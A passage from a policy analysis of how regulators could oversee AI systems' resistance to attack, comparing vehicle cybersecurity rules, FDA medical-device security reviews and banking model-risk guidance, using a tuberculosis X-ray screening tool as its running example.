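The X-ray company will keep such records only if it has a reason to, and a regulator can give it one. When regulators audit the process, the law requires a provider to identify possible attacks on its system, protect against them, test the protection and fix whatever fails. An inspector then checks that the provider does this, and nobody has to quantify the finished system's robustness.

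An audit examines the training records, which a test of the finished model does not. A test score covers only attacks already tried, whereas a company with a working process will learn of new attacks and respond to them. The company's engineers know the system better than any official, so it makes sense for them to search for its weaknesses.

### When to regulate management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines when management-based rules are likely to succeed. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods, performance-based rules prescribe results, and management-based rules require a firm to plan how it will achieve a public goal. Prescribing technology works if firms are similar and their methods change slowly, because one solution can then suit them all. Prescribing results works if the regulator can measure them at a reasonable cost. Where neither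 condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for regulating management. Adversarial robustness fits this case well because it has no accepted measure, and a defence that suits a system that reads X-rays may be useless in a hiring tool.

Food safety is one example. Meat inspectors in the United States used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor whether the limits are met, and correct any breach. Plants write their own plans and need no advance approval, but inspectors can read the plans and records and take samples.

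Whether a firm takes such planning seriously depends on what it stands to gain. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C. Only afterwards does it learn whether carrying out the plan would bring it a gain or a loss, M. Left to itself, it plans if the gain it expects, E(M), is greater than C, and it carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. The regulator can change both decisions with an expected penalty P₁ for not planning and another, P₂, for planning without following through:

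plan if E(M) − C > −P₁

carry out the plan if M > −P₂

Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the firm, which will do it voluntarily if it costs less. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem that the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan.

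An AI provider is in this position if it must repair every weakness it finds but nobody checks how hard it searched. The regulator therefore has to enforce both the search and the repair. Coglianese and Lazer consider this situation the most common and the most demanding. If inspectors cannot judge the planning, the firm will write plans that minimise its own costs.

If the rule requires only "appropriate" procedures, as Article 15 requires "appropriate" solutions, inspectors may enforce it arbitrarily and firms may exploit the ambiguity. But if it prescribes every step, firms are no longer free to find better procedures.

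### A certificate for the carmaker and an approval for the car

The United Nations' vehicle forum, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes technical rules that the EU, Japan and many other countries apply. To address hacking, it chose to regulate how manufacturers manage the risk. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a national approval authority to assess the manufacturer first and then each type of vehicle, but it sets no figure for how well a car must resist attack.

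The manufacturer first applies for a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for dealing with attacks. It must show that the system covers development, production and the years after production ends, for as long as any vehicle of the type remains in use. It needs processes for identifying risks, rating and treating them, testing vehicles, keeping the risk assessment current and responding to new attacks. It must also explain how it manages its dependence on suppliers. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements.

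With a valid certificate, the manufacturer can apply for approval of a particular vehicle type. It submits its risk assessment, a description of the protective measures, and its tests and their results. The authority, or a testing organisation known as a technical service, checks these documents and then tests a vehicle to verify that a sample of the measures is in place, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped a listed threat, failed to put proportionate protection in place, tested too little or supplied too little information.

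An annex lists the threats in about thirty main entries, from dishonest staff with access to the maker's servers to forged software updates and infected USB sticks. It pairs threats with protective measures. The measure against forged messages, for example, is for the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic. The manufacturer must consider every listed threat and "any other relevant risk", and must find another measure if the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of wording, because it gives inspectors something definite to check without restricting engineers to it.

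After approval, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year, including any new attacks, and confirm that the protective measures still work. The authority verifies the report, can require repairs, and can withdraw the management certificate if the response is inadequate. The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects cybersecurity.

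### Analysing the threat from a taped speed sign

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but does not explain how to carry one out. Most manufacturers follow ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says the regulation's requirements map closely to that standard.

Imagine a car whose camera reads speed signs and whose cruise control adjusts the speed to match. Someone puts a strip of tape on a 30 km/h sign, and the model reads it as 80. An analyst following the standard would work through the case roughly like this:

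| Step | Entry for the taped sign |
|---|---|
| Asset | The speed limit that the camera system passes to the cruise control, which has to be correct |
| Damage scenario | The car accelerates to 80 km/h in a 30 km/h street and hits a pedestrian |
| Threat scenario | Someone alters a sign so that the model misreads it |
| Impact | Severe for safety, on a four-step scale from negligible to severe |
| Attack path | Find a pattern of tape that fools the model, stick it on a sign, wait for a car that is using the function |
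| Feasibility | High, medium, low or very low |
| Risk | A value from 1 to 5, combining impact and feasibility |
| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk |

Feasibility is the hardest entry to rate. One accepted method scores the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. Finding the right pattern may take a specialist with a copy of the camera several weeks, but anyone who has seen a photograph of the pattern can repeat the attack with a ladder and a roll of tape. An analyst will therefore rate the attack as difficult or easy depending on whether they score finding the pattern or copying it. The standard also lets each company choose how to combine feasibility and impact into a risk value, and it sets no threshold for acceptable risk.

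The company could avoid the risk by removing the function, share it with a supplier or insurer, or retain it and record why. It could also reduce the risk by training the model on altered signs, but an assessor would then need to know how robust the retrained model is, which is difficult to measure.

A car could compare its reading of a speed-limit sign with the limit stored in its map and refuse to accelerate when they disagree. Engineers can test this by feeding in a reading of 80 km/h on a 30 km/h street and watching what the car does. They don't need to know the robust accuracy of the model that reads the signs, because they assume the attack on it succeeds.

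A map check has its own weaknesses, because maps go out of date and miss temporary limits at roadworks. If the car always obeys the lower of the two limits, an attacker can cover the first digit of a 130 sign and make cars slow sharply on a motorway. A good threat analysis would list this as a new attack path and treat it too. The analysis does not measure robustness, but it can lead engineers to put the protection where they can test it.

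It is less clear that Regulation 155 obliges a carmaker to consider the tape. The annex mentions interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Against these threats it lists controls on remote access and unauthorised access, neither of which stops a person with tape. For a different threat, the falsifying of vehicle data, it makes the more useful suggestion of comparing data from several sources. It does not mention trained models or training data.

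The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a carmaker might argue that tape on a sign touches no such component. An authority could answer that the attack works only through the camera, and that the duty to consider any other relevant risk is broad enough to include it. For model poisoning, the nearest entry in the annex concerns supplied hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, which describes a doctored pre-trained network quite well.

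### What the rule changed

The EU applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2024. Great Britain followed for new types on 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne.

Several older models left the European market as the 2024 date approached. *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* (Kaufmann, 2024) lists the Volkswagen Up and Transporter T6.1 and the Porsche Macan, Boxster and Cayman. S&P Global checked nine models that the press had linked to the rule and confirmed the link for five: the three Porsches and the Audi R8 and TT.

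No authority seems to have tested these cars and turned them down. Volkswagen's brand chief said the company would have had to fit a completely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive. The T6.1 was near the end of its life, and its successors were already on sale. Mercedes-Benz said the rule did not affect its range. S&P Global estimated that upgrading an existing model would easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features.

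Older designs had an easier route to approval. If a manufacturer had developed a vehicle before it had a certified management system, and obtained approval before July 2024, it had to show only that it had considered cybersecurity adequately. The withdrawals show that a rule without a metric can still be strict enough to change what companies sell, but they are not evidence that the cars still on sale are harder to attack.

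Under the rule, each authority sets its own minimum performance level for each requirement. Other countries must accept its approvals, because approvals under UN regulations are mutually recognised, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A carmaker could therefore look for the most lenient authority. To prevent this, an authority must share its methods and minimum levels with the others at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. The others can comment, and if the authorities cannot agree, a UN working party decides on a common interpretation that binds them all.

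This procedure creates a common standard gradually, through disputes about particular cases. UNECE does not require authorities to publish what they share, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far their levels differ. The guidance was still changing in August 2026, when Britain proposed an addition on when an authority must refuse approval. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the proposal among the working group's documents.

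### Good procedures and weak products

A carmaker could follow all its procedures and still sell a car that is easy to attack. For example, its engineers may rate the taped-sign attack as barely feasible because none of them knows how such attacks work. An auditor who checks only that the assessment exists will miss this mistake.

Under Regulation 155, the authority approves the vehicle as well as the process, but the vehicle test is meant only to verify that the manufacturer has built the measures it documented. The test also concentrates on the risks that the manufacturer rated high, so a threat that the engineers underrated may escape testing too. The authority can test other things, and it must refuse approval if the protection is out of proportion to the risk, but to do either it needs examiners who can recognise a bad risk assessment.

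Food regulators deal with the same weakness by adding tests. Alongside the plants' own plans, the Department of Agriculture set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in meat samples. Coglianese and Lazer report that such tests are not enough on their own, because samples are few and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results are ready. The tests can still reveal that a plan is not working.

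Attack programs could serve the same purpose for AI. A good score under a known attack proves little, but a bad score shows conclusively that the model is vulnerable to that attack. If an assessor runs a standard attack and the model fails in a way that the company's own risk assessment had ruled out, the assessor has reliable evidence about the company's process, even without an agreed passing score.

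### Safety cases for driverless cars

The newest UN vehicle rules require more than a sound process. In June 2026 the forum approved rules for automated driving systems, which drive without human help under defined conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require audited safety management and continuous monitoring after sale. The delegate who presented the draft explained that it relies more on these measures and a safety case than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

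A safety case is a structured argument, made up of claims, the reasoning behind them and the evidence for each, that a particular product is safe enough. The manufacturer must argue that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the authority reviews the argument. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance metric.

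This responds to part of the objection about weak products, because a carmaker must make and support claims about the car as well as describe its procedures. The comparison with a human driver also gives an assessor a basis for judging the car. A careful driver would not accelerate to 80 past a row of houses because of some tape, so a car that does so falls short. The comparison is less helpful when an attacker puts up a professionally forged sign that would also deceive people, or uses a pattern that only a model could misread.

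The binding version of these rules is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The guidance on applying it was still a draft when the forum voted. The European Union already has a rule for fully automated vehicles, which combines performance tests with a safety management system and documents from the manufacturer.

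Inside Global Tech reports that the UN rules require automated driving systems to include cybersecurity, but approval authorities have little guidance on how to examine a trained model. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), when Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in March 2025, they pointed out that authorities and technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI. A year later, Sweden's delegate said the forum still needed to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI. The carmakers' association had raised the matter at a session in 2023, when its expert called "poisoned data" a major issue that the forum had to address, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

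ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, fills some of this gap. It extends the industry's safety standards to AI components and covers how a company specifies, collects and checks training data. It also requires an argument, with evidence, that the component is safe enough. But it deals mainly with models that perform poorly or contain errors, and much less with models that somebody is trying to fool. That is closer to the accidental failures in Article 15(4) of the AI Act than to the attacks in Article 15(5). A carmaker would itself need to combine the treatment of attackers in ISO/SAE 21434 with the data controls in ISO/PAS 8800.

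Carmakers do have the advantage that safety systems in regulated vehicles do not learn while in use, according to a UN paper on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and have reassessed before sending out the update. An attacker could still poison the data that cars send back for the next version, but the manufacturer and the authority can check for this each time the system is retrained.

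### What an auditor would ask the X-ray company

The AI Act does not require a separate certificate for managing attacks, and its Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because they fall under Section B of Annex I. Someone would therefore have to adapt Regulation 155 before using it for AI systems. A notified body that adapted it for the X-ray tool would look at the company first. It would ask who is responsible for handling attacks on the tool and whether that person can delay a release. It would also check how the company chooses its hospitals and pre-trained network, and how it responds when a researcher publishes a new attack on image models.

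The auditor should then follow a few cases from start to finish. They might pick one film at random and ask the company to trace it from the hospital's archive to the training program and name everyone who could have changed its label. They might also ask for the last attack that succeeded in the company's own tests and for proof of what changed afterwards. The auditor should worry more if the company's tests have never found a weakness than if they have led to a long list of repairs.

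The company would submit a threat analysis for the tool itself. It should cover at least the relabelled films, the doctored network with its white square, the visa applicant's altered pixels and the healthy friend's film. The company would have to guard against the friend's film by getting the clinic to check the patient's identity and accept only images the scanner has signed. The auditor can test the second measure in minutes by submitting an unsigned film.

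After approval, the company would report every year on new attacks and on whether its protection still works. This would help with a problem in the AI Act, which does not require a fresh assessment when a new attack is published. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party what happens to such duties when a manufacturer goes out of business (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The same question would arise here, because clinics may keep using the tool for years after a small company has closed.

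The approach would also need a list of threats like the annex to Regulation 155. Without one, an auditor would have to rely on the company's own idea of what could go wrong. The list could start with the attacks named in Article 15(5), but someone would have to break them down into specific cases and add new ones as attackers find them.

A hiring tool is a harder case, because its provider carries out the assessment alone. A market surveillance authority might ask for the records later, but unless that is likely, the expected penalty for a superficial search is small. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, such a provider has good reason not to search thoroughly.

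## Review an evidence file: the precedent of medical devices

Medical device regulators check how hard a company searched for weaknesses before it may sell a device. The company must submit a file that explains who might attack the device, what the company did about it, how it tested those protections and what risk remains. A reviewer reads the file, asks for more evidence if it is thin, and can refuse the device.

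The reviewer only has to decide whether this X-ray tool is safe enough to screen chest films in clinics, which doesn't require a common scale for comparing it with, say, a hiring tool. Courts work in much the same way when they decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care, which has no unit of measurement. The company can work out which changes an attacker could make to an image, because it knows how films travel from the scanner to the tool, who handles them on the way and who would gain from a wrong answer, whereas a researcher who tests models in general has to guess.

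An evidence file also covers more than an audit of procedures, because the company has to justify the product itself. A company with an excellent process but an easily fooled model would still have to explain the model's weakness.

### What American law requires

The United States has a detailed version of this approach. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the internet condition broadly, so even a device with only a USB port meets it, because somebody could connect it.

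The applicant must submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device is sold. It must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must patch known weaknesses on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other software components in the device.

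The statute does not specify how to prove any of this. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, reissued in February 2026, describes the file that reviewers hope to see. The guidance isn't binding, and a company may satisfy the law in another way.

| Part of the file | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Possible attacks on the whole system, from suppliers to disposal, and the assumptions behind the analysis |
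| Security risk assessment | A score for each risk before and after protection, with the scoring method and the acceptance criteria |
| Architecture views | Diagrams and text that show every connection, how one attack could harm many patients, how updates reach the device, and how the company protects the functions on which safety depends |
| Software bill of materials | Each component, whether its maker still supports it, when support ends and what vulnerabilities it has |
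| Test reports | Results of fuzz tests, which feed in malformed data, of scans for known vulnerabilities, and of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in |
| Labelling and plan for after sale | What users must do to keep the device secure, and how the company will find and fix new weaknesses |

The company should link each threat to the measure against it and each measure to a test. A reviewer can then pick any threat and follow it through the file, and will notice if a measure or test is missing.

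When manufacturers assess safety risks, they normally estimate how often a fault will occur. The FDA considers this impossible for attacks, because manufacturers can't derive the probability from past incidents or a model. Companies should instead assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, and assume that this will get easier over the device's life. If a hired tester has carried out an attack once, the company can't dismiss it just because no criminal has tried it yet. This approach suits AI systems well, because few attacks on them have been recorded.

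The guidance gives no figure for "reasonable assurance" either. In the FDA's general device regulations, reasonable assurance of safety means that valid scientific evidence shows the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks. Since nobody can calculate the probability of an attack, a reviewer has to judge whether the protection is adequate for what could go wrong. The agency accepts that no device can be completely secure, but holds that a system without adequate security controls has no reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

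### How the FDA can refuse a device

Most AI-enabled devices take a route known as 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA also considers threats that have appeared since it cleared the older device, so matching that device's security may not be enough. It gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds alarms at a central nursing station and lacks the encryption needed to resist a recently discovered attack. The FDA would ask for more data. If the data were inadequate, it would probably block the software's sale through 510(k) by finding it not substantially equivalent, because nurses who can't rely on the alarms can't monitor patients properly.

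According to *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance*, a page from the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, the FDA can also put a submission on hold at technical screening, before anyone weighs its arguments, if the submission lacks information that the statute requires. Reviewers usually raise other gaps later.

### The draft guidance on AI

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, including a section on attacks. The section lists data poisoning, manipulated inputs (which the FDA calls "model evasion"), model theft, leaks of training data, and attacks that introduce bias or gradually degrade performance.

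The draft is not yet final. The FDA put it on the B-list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, meaning the agency would finish it if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The draft asks companies to extend the threat model, the risk assessment and the rest of the file to AI, and to explain why their security tests suit the model's risks. At a minimum, they should run fuzz tests and penetration tests. To counter data poisoning, the FDA suggests authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies and checking the files' digital fingerprints. To counter manipulated inputs, it suggests adversarial training and strict checks on what enters the model, and reporting any accuracy lost.

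These minimum tests are poorly suited to checking how a model handles manipulated inputs. A fuzz test might send the X-ray tool a truncated file to see whether it crashes, but a film with subtly altered pixels is a valid file. A penetration test may show whether an intruder can reach the tool, but not how the model reads an altered film. A company could therefore run both tests and never attack its model. The reviewer's best chance of catching this is the request that the company explain why its tests are suitable, but this only helps if the reviewer knows what an adaptive attack is.

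The draft is stronger on where a model came from. The company should describe the model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. If it started from a pre-trained network, it should identify the data used to train that network and explain how it obtained the network. The X-ray company may not know what data the publisher used, but the reviewer then at least learns that this information is missing.

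Reviewers also have a list of threats to check against. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation published CR515, a report on the security of machine-learning devices, and the FDA has since added it to its database of recognised standards (AAMI, 2026). 24x7's *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515* dates the recognition to 19 February 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the report describes 15 types of threat, including poisoned data and models, manipulated inputs and compromised third-party components. The annex to Regulation 155 serves roughly the same purpose for cars.

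The law firm Hogan Lovells also reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, including about poisoning and products that never go online. This is the firm's impression rather than a count, but it suggests that reviewers are not waiting for the final guidance.

### The European file

In the EU, a notified body reviews the file for a device like the X-ray tool. The essential requirements are in Annex I of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk balance. They must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. They must tell users what IT security measures the software needs, and must protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended.

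The clause on unauthorised access does not fit either of the main attacks on the X-ray tool very well. Someone might relabel films in a hospital archive before the device exists, and the visa applicant's altered film could arrive through the clinic's normal upload. A reviewer would have to rely on the broader duties to manage risk and keep information secure.

MDCG 2019-16, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group of member states' authorities, explains the security clauses. It treats testing as the main way to verify security and mentions fuzz tests, vulnerability scans and penetration tests, but has no chapter on machine learning. MDCG 2025-6, written later with the EU's AI Board, answers questions on how device law and the AI Act apply together. It treats the AI Act's requirements as additions to the device rules and sets no pass mark for resistance to attack.

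German notified bodies wrote their own questionnaire for AI in medical devices. It asks where the data came from, who labelled them and how, and how the manufacturer kept training data apart from test data. These questions are mainly about quality, but a reviewer who wants to know who could have poisoned the training data needs the same answers. The questionnaire also covers devices that keep learning in use, which the notified bodies consider certifiable only if the manufacturer takes measures to keep them within the limits of what it validated.

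### Article 15 may never apply to devices

The Commission's proposed revision of device law could move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I before Article 15 binds them. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes the proposal as making the device rules the primary framework. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act shows that only the rule that classifies a product as high-risk, a few provisions on testing, and the articles that amend other laws apply to products in Section B.

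Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), from late November, whereas the Council's progress report put the vote in early 2027. The Council and Parliament would still have to agree on a text.

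TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the device reform as cover for taking devices out of the AI Act. In *Medizinprodukte*, it criticises the member states' position because that position would mean fewer independent checks. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from those checks, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) gives the industry's view that one route through device law would be enough.

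The X-ray company would have to submit a file either way. But after the move, no provision of EU law that binds the company would mention poisoning or manipulated inputs, unless the Commission used its power to add one. A reviewer could still ask about them under "information security", but the company would have more room to argue that it didn't have to answer.

### Approving updates in advance

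The X-ray company will want to retrain its tool as new hospitals join, and a full review of every version would be slow. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued the final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and a later version in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

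The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

Suppose the plan lets the company add films from up to five hospitals a year if each new version still detects at least 95% of the confirmed cases in a fixed set of test films. This condition protects well against accidents but not against a backdoor, which ordinary test films would not trigger. The plan therefore has to cover the data as well as the score. For example, it could require the company to check who could edit each new hospital's labels and to repeat its attacks on every retrained version.

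The FDA's cybersecurity guidance makes it easy to overlook the security risk of retraining a model. It lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone among those unlikely to affect security, and the agency accepts a shorter security file for them. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but retraining also leaves the structure and connections alone, and it is when poisoned films can enter the training data. The agency says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer can still ask for evidence, but a company that follows the list may not volunteer it.

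### A file for the X-ray tool

A file for the X-ray tool might contain these two entries. The figures are invented.

| | Relabelled films | Altered film |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with access to one hospital's archive relabels tuberculous films as healthy before training | A visa applicant has someone alter the pixels of a film so that the tool reports nothing wrong |
| Claim | Nobody at a single hospital can relabel enough films to make the tool overlook tuberculosis without the company noticing before release | The tool rejects any film that has changed since the scanner produced it |
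| Evidence | Access logs, file fingerprints, a second reading of a random sample of films, and experiments with deliberately wrong labels | An independent test of the signature check, and an adaptive attack on the model behind it |
| Residual risk | A small number of well-chosen wrong labels | An attacker with control of the scanner or its signing key |

A fingerprint does not reveal a label that the attacker changed before the hospital computed the fingerprint, so a second reading of the films matters more. Suppose the hospital supplied 4,000 films labelled healthy, and two radiologists re-read 100 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the labels. If 300 of the 4,000 show tuberculosis, the chance that the sample contains none of them is less than one in a thousand. If only 40 do, the chance is about 36%, and re-reading 300 films instead would lower it to about 4%.

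The sample size needed depends on how many wrong labels would do harm. The company can find out by deliberately mislabelling different numbers of films and retraining the tool each time. If 40 wrong labels make no noticeable difference and 300 teach the tool to overlook a certain kind of shadow, a sample of 100 gives good protection against an attack that uses 300. The reviewer should still ask about the numbers in between and how the company chose the films it mislabelled, because an attacker who picks films carefully may need fewer of them. Radiologists also miss some cases, so the real chance of overlooking the attack is a little higher than the calculated one.

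The FDA's advice on threat models is useful for the case of the altered film. The FDA recommends assuming that the attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend messages. A signature that covers only the image would not be enough, because the attacker could resend a genuine, signed film of a healthy patient under the applicant's name. The signature also has to cover the patient's identity and the time. Testers can submit an unsigned film, an altered film and an old film with a new name, and the tool should reject all three.

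The company should attack the model anyway. Suppose a skilled tester with a full copy of the model can make it miss 70% of tuberculous films. An honest company would include this result in the file, because it shows the reviewer that the tool's protection depends almost entirely on the signature. The reviewer would then ask who holds the signing keys and what happens in clinics whose scanners are too old to sign anything. The company might have to exclude those clinics from the intended use and say so in the instructions.

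Having a radiologist read a random 10% of the films that the tool has passed would reduce the dependence on signatures, because the tiny changes would not deceive a human reader. A single altered film would have only a 10% chance of being read, so the check would be poor at stopping one person. It would be good at exposing organised fraud, since if a business sold altered films to 20 applicants, the chance of at least one film being read would be 88%.

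The reviewer should accept less residual risk in the first entry than in the second. Relabelled films would affect patients at every clinic that uses the tool, while an altered film conceals one patient's disease, although that patient may infect others. For this reason, the FDA asks for a separate view of attacks that could harm many patients.

### Different reviewers and well-written files

Two competent reviewers could disagree about this file. One might accept the 10% reading as a second barrier, and the other might want 30%. Judges also disagree, but appeals and published decisions limit how much. The FDA publishes summaries of most of the devices it authorises but not the files, so outsiders can't compare what different reviewers demand. A regulator could measure the disagreement by occasionally giving the same file to two teams working independently. It could also keep a private record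 of which evidence it accepted against each type of attack.

A more serious worry is that a good consultant can write a convincing file for a weak device. The FDA designed its requests partly to make this difficult. A penetration test report should state how independent and expert the testers were, how long they worked and what methods they used. If an outside firm did the work, the company should submit the firm's original report, not a summary, and explain every finding it decided not to fix. For products already on sale, the FDA also asks for figures that good writing can't improve, such as the share of known vulnerabilities the company has patched and how long it took.

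There is little data on how well any of this works. No public figures show how many devices the FDA has refused over cybersecurity, let alone over attacks on a trained model. Trade guides such as MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* (2026) list common reasons for rejection but don't give a rejection rate.

In 2017 Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States for a software update, because someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed their settings. Those pacemakers had passed an earlier, less demanding review, so the recall supports requiring a better evidence file but doesn't show that the present one is good enough. Mitra and colleagues (2025) analysed public data on recalls, adverse events and known vulnerabilities of AI-enabled devices, and concluded that manufacturers need to address security before sale.

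A low number of recalls for attacks on AI models would not be reassuring, though. If a manipulated film made the X-ray tool miss a case, the clinic might never discover the error, and if it did, it would probably record an ordinary missed diagnosis.

The reviewer also depends on the company for nearly everything in the file. An expert can notice that the file omits the pre-trained network, or that the testers had only two days. But if the testers overlooked a way to fool the model, it will not be in the file, and the reviewer is unlikely to discover it by reading.

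## Require independent challenge and limit use: the precedent of financial model risk rules

Someone who attacks the X-ray tool is more likely to find such a weakness than someone who reads about the company's tests. Banking supervisors expect a bank to choose challengers who did not build the model and who have the power to get it changed. Supervisors also expect these challengers to miss things, so the more uncertainty remains about a model, the more the bank has to limit its use or set aside money against losses.

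This lets a regulator with weak evidence approve the X-ray tool only for uses in which a wrong answer does little harm, and widen the approval as evidence accumulates. Refusing the tool would deprive clinics of a screening method that probably works, but approving it without limits would expose patients to attacks that nobody has ruled out. Limits on use protect patients even when an attack succeeds. If a doctor reads every film anyway, for example, fooling the tool isn't enough to get an infectious person sent home.

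The approach also changes what a provider gains by looking for weaknesses. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm avoids planning if it expects the findings to hurt it. But if the X-ray company can sell to more clinics once it has shown how its tool holds up against skilled attackers, the extra sales may cover the cost of a thorough search.

### Effective challenge

These rules follow the pattern of *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The guidance defines a model as any quantitative method that turns data into estimates. It says a model can cause losses if it contains an error, or if it is sound but a bank uses it for a purpose it does not suit.

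A bank should keep an inventory of its models that records each model's purpose, input sources, restrictions on use and last validation date. It should examine most closely the models whose failure would hurt it most. Banks commonly sort their models into tiers to do this, although the agencies wrote only of "materiality".

To validate a model, reviewers examine whether its design and data make sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened, a step the agencies call outcomes analysis. They should also change the inputs slightly and check whether the output changes sharply. This resembles a test for manipulated inputs, but reviewers don't normally search for the most harmful change, so a credit model could be stable under a thousand random changes and still fail on one that a fraudster finds.

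All of this should amount to effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the competence, independence and authority to change the outcome. The agencies wanted banks to separate reviewers from developers and to pay reviewers for the quality of their criticism. They suggested judging reviewers' influence by actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of their findings. They trusted a model's users less, because traders seldom complain about a model that makes their results look good.

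If reviewers find a serious deficiency, the bank should stop using the model or use it "only under very tight constraints" until the problem is fixed. If the bank can't validate a model properly before using it, for example because it has too little data, it should tell users and senior managers and add other controls. Most AI systems can't be validated properly against attacks before they are used.

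A bank can also allow for uncertainty by making a model's estimates more pessimistic or by holding extra capital. The agencies warned that such a margin may be illusory, because an extreme value from a badly estimated distribution is not necessarily cautious. A margin on a robustness score may be illusory too. If a regulator wanted 40% robust accuracy and required 50% to be safe, it would still have passed the purification defence whose reported score of 54.90% fell to 6.08% under a better attack. Limiting use is safer than adding a margin to the required score, because it doesn't depend on the reported score being nearly right.

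### The 2026 replacement and its counterparts abroad

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge and the idea of limiting a model's use when a bank needs it before validation is complete. But the agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they let each bank decide how often to review its models, whereas the 2011 text called for a review at least every year. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

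A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models are still covered, so the guidance applies to a neural network that scores loan applicants but not to a chatbot that interviews them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, objects that bankers must now settle many questions about AI themselves. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

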